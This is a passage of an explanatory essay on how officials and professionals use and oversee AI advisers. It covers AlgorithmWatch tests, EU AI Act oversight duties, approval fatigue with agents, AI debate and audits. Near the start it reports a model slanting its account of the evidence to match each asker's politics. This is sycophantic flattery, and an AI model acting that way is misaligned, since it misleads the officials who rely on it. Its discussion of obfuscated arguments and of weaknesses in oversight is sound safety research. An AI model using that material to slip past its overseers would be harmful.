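AlgorithmWatch, which monitors the social effects of automated systems, is more worried about how officials already use chatbots. Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper he often used chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Wildberger said he asks for structure and a few more ideas, reflects, and tries again. That is closer to building understanding than to taking an answer, but the chatbot still influences which ideas he considers, and the public has no record of it.

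AlgorithmWatch tested how much an answer can depend on who is asking. It had a model draft replies to two politicians' offices that had each written to ask what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supported. The reply to a centre-left politician favoured strong regulation, and the reply to a centre-right politician favoured caution, both with "medium confidence".

The letters differed in the views they expressed as well as the name. One office said it supported strong regulation and the other said it was worried about sweeping rules, so the model may have been responding to those views. That would still be a serious fault, because the reader's hopes do not change what the evidence supports. Marsh notes that the tests were small and that similar changes did not always have this effect.

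In another test, a model rated an argument for nuclear power 0.78 out of 1 when it appeared to come from a university economics institute, and 0.58 when it appeared to come from a foundation that opposes nuclear power. Many people would give the higher rating when it came from the foundation, since an argument that persuades an opponent may be unusually good. An official who checked the facts in either reply would find no errors.

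Marsh therefore considers the advice to keep a "human in the loop" too vague. He proposes that officials treat every output as a first draft containing choices they did not make, and show how they challenged or accepted those choices. He also proposes that colleagues record and discuss their use of AI, because one person can't see that a whole department is getting the same slanted answer.

The two camps agree on more than their tone suggests. Forethought wants evaluators to check whether AI systems contradict themselves when they talk to different audiences. AlgorithmWatch did this kind of check. They disagree mainly about timing. Waiting for good safeguards would not stop officials from using chatbots, as Wildberger's case shows, so evaluators need to test the systems that officials already use.

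### Several advisers and public reasons

Another safeguard is to give officials more than one adviser. *Machine Advisors* (Špecián, 2024) considers using LLMs instead of human experts to advise elected assemblies. Each member could ask as many questions as they liked, in plain language and across several fields, instead of sharing one hearing with a panel of specialists. Members would then debate and vote without AI. Špecián expects debate to expose some of the models' errors and voting to cancel out many of the rest.

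Voting in an assembly cancels errors only if members make different ones. If 101 members each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of one another, a majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all follow the same AI model and it is right 60 per cent of the time, so is the majority. An assembly that bought the same assistant for every member could lose much of the benefit of having many members.

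Špecián suggests comparing the answers of several models trained on different data. Agreement would be some evidence that a claim is true, although models can make the same mistakes. But a set of true statements can still mislead through what it leaves out or puts first. He therefore also wants models to argue against each other and write dissenting opinions, an idea he takes from the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk's work on human expert committees.

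In the flood case, one adviser might recommend the wall because it would leave the fewest homes flooded. Another might oppose it because it would make the villagers worse off than they are now. If both accept the same flood risks, the official can see that their disagreement is about k and that more data won't resolve it. If they disagree about the risks, she can ask an engineer.

The official must then explain her decision to the public. Špecián values debate in assemblies partly because it obliges members to give reasons that others can challenge. The villagers can dispute the claim that their homes should count the same as any others, or ask for compensation. If the council tells them only that its system recommended the wall, they have no reasons to challenge. Marsh cites a Swiss government AI centre that requires officials to be able at all times to justify any decision based on generative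 AI, but he wants the centre to explain how. An official could do so by publishing the forecasts separately from the weights she gave to different people's losses.

Some officials will not want to tell 200 households that the council has accepted a higher flood risk for them to protect the town. Doing so is unpleasant and may lose them votes, so a recommendation that hides the trade-off can be attractive. Some of the public may not object either. Pérez-Ortiz cites a 2020 survey in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. But the algorithm's developers would still have to decide how much weight to give a flooded village home, and the villagers could not vote them out.

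## Overseeing a system that knows more than its user

Hospitals, courts and councils that use AI usually make someone responsible for stopping it when it goes wrong. This overseer has to notice when the system is about to cause harm and be able to prevent it, but she doesn't have to be better than the system at diagnosis or forecasting. The more the system's output relies on knowledge she lacks, the harder it is for her to notice that it is about to cause harm.

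### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer must meet four conditions to be effective. The last column shows how the breathless man's doctor could fail each one.

| Condition | What it means | How the doctor could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to act | She can change what the system does or what follows from it | The software orders the scan before she can cancel it |
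| Knowledge | She can see the risk and knows what would reduce it | She can't tell that the system has misread the record |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out | She has been awake for 24 hours |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Her bonus depends on how many patients she clears |

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for what happens. If a hospital names a doctor as overseer without giving her the power or the knowledge, she can be blamed for the outcome but can't oversee the system effectively. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and the researchers leave open how much of each is enough.

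Ordinary working arrangements can undermine oversight. An overseer who has to file a report every time she overrules the system may let doubtful outputs pass. A hiring manager may find that preventing unfairness conflicts with inviting only the strongest candidates. Many doctors are in a similar position because they oversee the same system they use to treat their patients.

An organisation can also offer a choice that makes no difference. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched an autonomous delivery drone and stepped in ten times when it ran into trouble. The screen always showed six possible actions, but for some participants a simulated AI had greyed out all but four, two or one. People left with a single action chose correctly more often and decided faster. The researchers had arranged for the drone to crash in the final round whatever anyone chose, and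 people with a single action felt less responsible when it did. Cutting the choice from six actions to two made no significant difference to accuracy or to how responsible people felt.

In this task, the AI improved safety only when it left participants no real choice. They could refuse the one remaining action, but they seldom did, and refusing could not save the drone. The AI also never greyed out a safe action. If a real system did, people could blame its overseer for a crash she could not prevent.

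An overseer's self-control and good intentions depend partly on how dull the work is. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline marks, or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark too generously.

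Tim Miller, who proposed evaluative AI, helped lead the work on *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which turns the conditions into questions an organisation can ask before it relies on an overseer. Does the overseer get the right information in time? Can she spot signs of trouble and interpret them correctly? Does she have the authority and skill to act, and can she do anything useful in the circumstances?

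Their framework also distinguishes three increasingly difficult jobs for an overseer: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors while it is running, and intervening so selectively that the overseer and the system together do better than either alone. A hospital that trains its doctors only for the first job should not expect them to do the third well.

### What European law requires

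The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems, including many used in medicine, hiring, credit scoring and public administration. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must supply a system in a form that enables its overseers, as far as is appropriate, to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
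- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The last two items concern the power to act and self-control, while the others mostly concern knowledge. Sterz and colleagues find little in the article about intentions, since the law regulates what people do rather than what they want. They also note that the article never mentions the system's inputs, which can contain errors like the mistyped weight described earlier.

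The article's mention of automation bias is unusual, and Sterz and colleagues think it looks out of place when other biases, tiredness and low motivation are left out. Awareness of the bias is also a weak defence against it, as the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial showed. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can warn a doctor about overreliance, but the hospital decides how much time she has for each patient. Another article of the Act does require organisations that use a system to give their overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

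None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already covers. A diagnostic system sold as a medical device will usually fall under the later date. Systems already in use when the rules take effect for them are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

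Regulators will then have to decide what counts as compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist is enough to confirm that a stop button exists, but to find out whether people press it when they should, someone has to plant errors and count how many go unnoticed.

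### Overseers who feel attentive

A doctor who sees one diagnosis at a time knows what to check, but AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, give their overseers far more to review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, and may repeatedly ask for permission. After enough requests, people stop paying attention to what they are approving, a problem known as approval fatigue. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its plan.

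Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that careless approvals could make later agents worse if developers train on them. Their position paper draws on other people's research, and the evidence on loss of skill is mixed. But a recent experiment supports their more basic point that a person can be involved without checking what matters.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it was wrong and failed an automatic check, with a comment that revealed the problem. In the other two, it was wrong but passed the check. The researchers had warned the participants that the check covered only basic functions.

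Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had also made some effort to check, as the table shows.

| How far the participant got | Tasks with a hidden defect |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
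| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following these steps. The biggest drop was between the second and third rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Only someone who suspected a problem with refunds would think to test one.

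Knowing what might be wrong seems to have mattered more than experience with AI agents. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 17 per cent, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. Participants fixed 28 per cent in the first half and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks led them to the defect.

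A visible failure may make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the effect may last longer than it suggests. The overall success rate also depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed 8 per cent of the defects in the hardest task and 75 per cent in the easiest. We therefore can't infer much from the experiment about how many errors programmers miss at work, but it shows that an overseer's confidence is poor evidence that she has checked the right thing.

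### Why better systems are harder to oversee

A better system makes fewer errors, but those that remain tend to be harder for its overseer to notice. Developers find faults largely through testers, reviewers and users, so they first fix the faults that people can recognise, leaving those that people like the overseer have already missed.

The next table gives an invented example with 1,000 patients. The doctor has the same skill in both cases and objects to 5 per cent of the system's correct answers.

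| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the doctor can recognise | 50 | 4 |
| Right answers she objects to | 45 | 49 |
| Chance that she is right when she objects | 53% | 8% |
| Errors left if she overrules every answer she objects to | 95 | 65 |

With the older system, her objections are right slightly more often than not, and acting on them removes five errors. With the newer one, acting on them more than triples the number of errors, because each override discards an answer that was much more likely to be right. The earlier rule for joint accuracy implies that she can help only by becoming far more selective.

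But she doesn't know which four of her 53 objections are good. If she acts on all of them, she does harm, and if she learns to ignore her doubts, she is no longer overseeing the system. She may also lose some of the skill that led her to the four good objections.

She is better placed to catch the system's errors when she has information it lacks, as the pilots who thought of the traffic at Hanover did. A doctor, for example, may be the only person her patient has told that he stopped taking his tablets last week. Errors caused by missing information can persist even when the system's reasoning improves greatly, and disappear only when it gets that information. A sensible overseer would therefore spend less time redoing the system's analysis and more time looking for information it lacks.

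That still leaves the errors that come from her knowing less.

### Teaching the person what the system knows

One way to close the gap is to teach the user. The best evidence that this is possible comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without human supervision, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players did not already have.

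Researchers searched the internal activity of the chess program AlphaZero for patterns that corresponded to concepts. They kept the concepts that human games did not reflect and that a second program could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions illustrating these concepts, then saw how AlphaZero would play them. All four did better when they tried new positions of the same kind.

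This result is remarkable because these players were among the people least likely to have anything left to learn, but it comes from only four players. If the lessons did nothing and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would improve one time in 16. There was also no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from practice with unfamiliar puzzles. The researchers measured whether the players could find AlphaZero's moves, not whether they could notice when AlphaZero was wrong.

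Chess also suits this kind of teaching unusually well, because better ideas win games. A pattern that a medical system detects might be a real sign of disease or an artifact of one hospital's scanner. Somebody would have to test it against patient outcomes before teaching it to doctors. When researchers turned neonatal nurses' unexplained judgements into a training programme, they had the advantage of blood tests that later showed which babies were infected.

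A system meant to teach clearly has to build understanding. A recommendation would have told the grandmasters what to play in one position, but they had to find the move in the next one alone. However, a doctor who learns mainly from the system may also learn its mistakes. If she has learned from it that a certain shadow on an X-ray is harmless, her agreement is no longer an independent check. She needs another source of knowledge, such as patients' outcomes or colleagues who trained without the system.

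The lessons would also have to continue, because a hospital may replace its system every year or two. Doctors would have to fit them around seeing patients, so teaching a small number of specialists is more realistic than teaching everyone who uses the system.

### Letting two systems argue

A designer can try to make each case easier to judge instead of teaching the doctor medicine. In AI debate, two models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Proponents hope that false claims are harder to defend than to attack, so that a judge who couldn't work out the truth alone can still find it. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, whether right or wrong.

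*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate and consultancy with questions about stories. The models could read and quote from the stories, but the judges could not read them. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. For LLM judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. Judges were also more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and their accuracy rose when the debaters were more persuasive.

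That last result is encouraging because a more persuasive answer-giving system can mislead people more effectively, whereas in a debate the opponent gets better at the same time.

Consultancy is a harsh stand-in for a real answer-giving assistant, though, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time by design. A judge who always followed it would be right only half the time. If an assistant is right 95 per cent of the time, a doctor who always follows it does better than the human judges did after a debate. The experiment shows that debate helps people judge a source they have no reason to trust, so it is the right test for oversight but not for everyday accuracy.

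Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested more kinds of task, including mathematics and programming, with LLMs as judges. Debate again did better than consultancy when the models had to argue for assigned answers. When the models could choose their side, judges still accepted wrong answers less often after debate than after consultancy. Compared with letting the judge answer directly, debate helped mainly where the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, and results on other tasks were mixed.

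A doctor can usually read the whole record. If she lacks the skill to interpret it, her situation is more like the tasks on which debate had mixed results than like the stories. Debate may therefore be most useful to people who lack time or information, such as an official who can't read 500 pages of evidence on flood risk but can check the passages each side quotes.

Later tests with people used more realistic questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had people judge factual claims about Covid-19, on which many already held strong views. Debate led to judgements that were 10 per cent more accurate overall than consultancy, and to better calibrated confidence. People with mainstream beliefs benefited more than sceptics. The researchers could score the answers because scientists had already settled them, but an official most needs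 help with questions that are still unsettled.

Debate can also fail because an argument is too long to check. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a wrong diagnosis with 100 steps, one of which is false. The opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can't say which step is false. If the judge has time to check only five steps, she has a 5 per cent chance of finding the false one. If she misses it, the argument looks the same to her as a complicated but honest one. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments, and making the debaters more capable does not necessarily solve it.

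Debate requires a system designed to build understanding, because the judge has to follow the arguments and decide. Unlike evaluative AI, debate has each side trying to win, which gives each a reason to look for the other's weakest point. Debate also takes time, so a hospital could reserve it for decisions that are both serious and disputed, and give doctors a plain recommendation for the rest.

### Checking an answer without understanding it

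In mathematics, people can now be sure of answers that they could not have found and may not be able to follow. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) includes its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company published the proof in ordinary mathematical language and in Lean, which lets a computer check every step against fixed logical rules. The check fails if any step does not follow, however convincing the argument sounds.

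The checker settles whether the theorem holds as written in Lean. People still have to confirm that it is the theorem they meant. Suppose a hospital wants proof that a pump never gives a patient more than 10 milligrams of a drug in any 60-minute period, but the formal statement applies the limit to each clock hour, such as 1:00 to 2:00. The proof could be correct even if the pump gave 10 milligrams at 1:55 and another 10 at 2:05, which is twice the intended limit in ten minutes.

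The person's task changes from understanding the solution to stating the problem, which is usually much easier but not trivial. A nurse would probably spot the fault in the pump's rule if the rule were stated in plain words, but might well miss it in code.

Diagnosis has no equivalent of Lean, because no set of rules lets a doctor deduce the cause of a patient's symptoms with certainty. The closest thing is a test that can confirm or rule out a diagnosis. If the system suspects a clot, a CT scan will usually show whether there is one, and the doctor doesn't have to know why the system suspected it.

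Checking the system's output works much better when it raises an alarm than when it gives reassurance, because the overseer can check alarms one by one. Suppose the system classifies 1,000 patients as having no clot, but five of them have one. To find all five, the hospital would have to scan all 1,000, which would be expensive and expose 995 people without clots to radiation. The overseer can therefore check reassurances only by sampling them or waiting to see who falls ill.

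Software can fully check some parts of a recommendation. It can compare a proposed prescription with the patient's recorded allergies, other drugs and maximum dose. In policy, it can confirm that a budget adds up or that a benefit decision follows the written eligibility rules. For the two flood plans, it can verify that the basin is the better choice when a flooded village home counts as more than 1.9 town homes, but not that the village would flood one year in twenty. In intelligence, it can confirm that a quotation appears in a report, but not that the informant was telling the truth.

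An assistant that gives answers suits this approach, as long as each answer comes with something that a program, a test or a person can check. Fok and Weld's argument about explanations applies even more strongly here, because an overseer who can't follow the reasoning can rely only on verification. However, the parts of a decision that a program can check completely are often the least doubtful.

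### Overseeing the process

An overseer who can't judge individual answers may still be able to judge many of them together. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into layers, using the example of an AI system that detects bleeding in brain scans. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a safety officer looks for patterns over days or weeks, and developers may retrain the model. In the compliance layer, someone enforces the hospital's legal and contractual duties. A hospital committee might restrict the system to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead might suspend it.

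The people in the last two layers don't have to read scans better than the system does. Suppose its accuracy falls from 95 to 90 per cent after an update. A radiologist who sees 20 of its reports a month should expect two errors instead of one, which wouldn't seem unusual to her. A group of hospitals that tracks 2,000 reports should expect 200 errors instead of 100. Chance would rarely move that total by more than about 20, so the group would notice the drop almost at once.

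Totals can also reveal faults that no single case shows. If the system misses 2 per cent of bleeds in men and 6 per cent in women, each missed bleed in a woman looks like bad luck to the doctor who treated her. Someone has to add up the cases by sex to see the difference.

Outcome tracking works only if the overseers learn the outcomes. If the system wrongly clears a patient, he may collapse a week later and go to another hospital, and the first hospital will count him as a success. Courts and intelligence agencies often don't learn the outcomes either, but they can audit the process. For example, they can change an irrelevant detail in a case, such as the politics of the person who will read the answer, and see whether the answer changes. This will catch some faults, but it will miss errors that appear in both versions.

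Tracking also detects harm only after it has happened, so the organisation has to limit how much can occur before it is detected. Suppose a system assesses 500 patients a week and its rate of dangerous misses jumps from 1 to 5 per cent, which adds 20 misses a week. Weekly audits would probably let the hospital stop the problem after about 20 extra misses, and audits every 13 weeks after as many as 260. The hospital could start a new system with fewer patients, or only those for whom a mistake is easy to correct, and add more as its record grows. It should decide in advance what result would make it stop using the system, because later it will have reasons to wait for more data.

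Limits matter even more for agents. Gaube and colleagues accept that nobody may be able to supervise several interacting agents in real time, and that such systems may need guardrails before anyone uses them. A hospital could let an agent read records and draft prescriptions but give it no means of sending them. This protects patients even if the person approving the drafts is tired, as long as the hospital also checks a sample of the approved drafts.

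Process oversight suits an answer-giving design because the treating doctor no longer has to catch every error herself. But auditors need a separate design that builds understanding by showing them where the system fails and helping them work out why. They also need doctors who can determine the right diagnosis without the system's help, because otherwise the audit will partly measure the system against itself.
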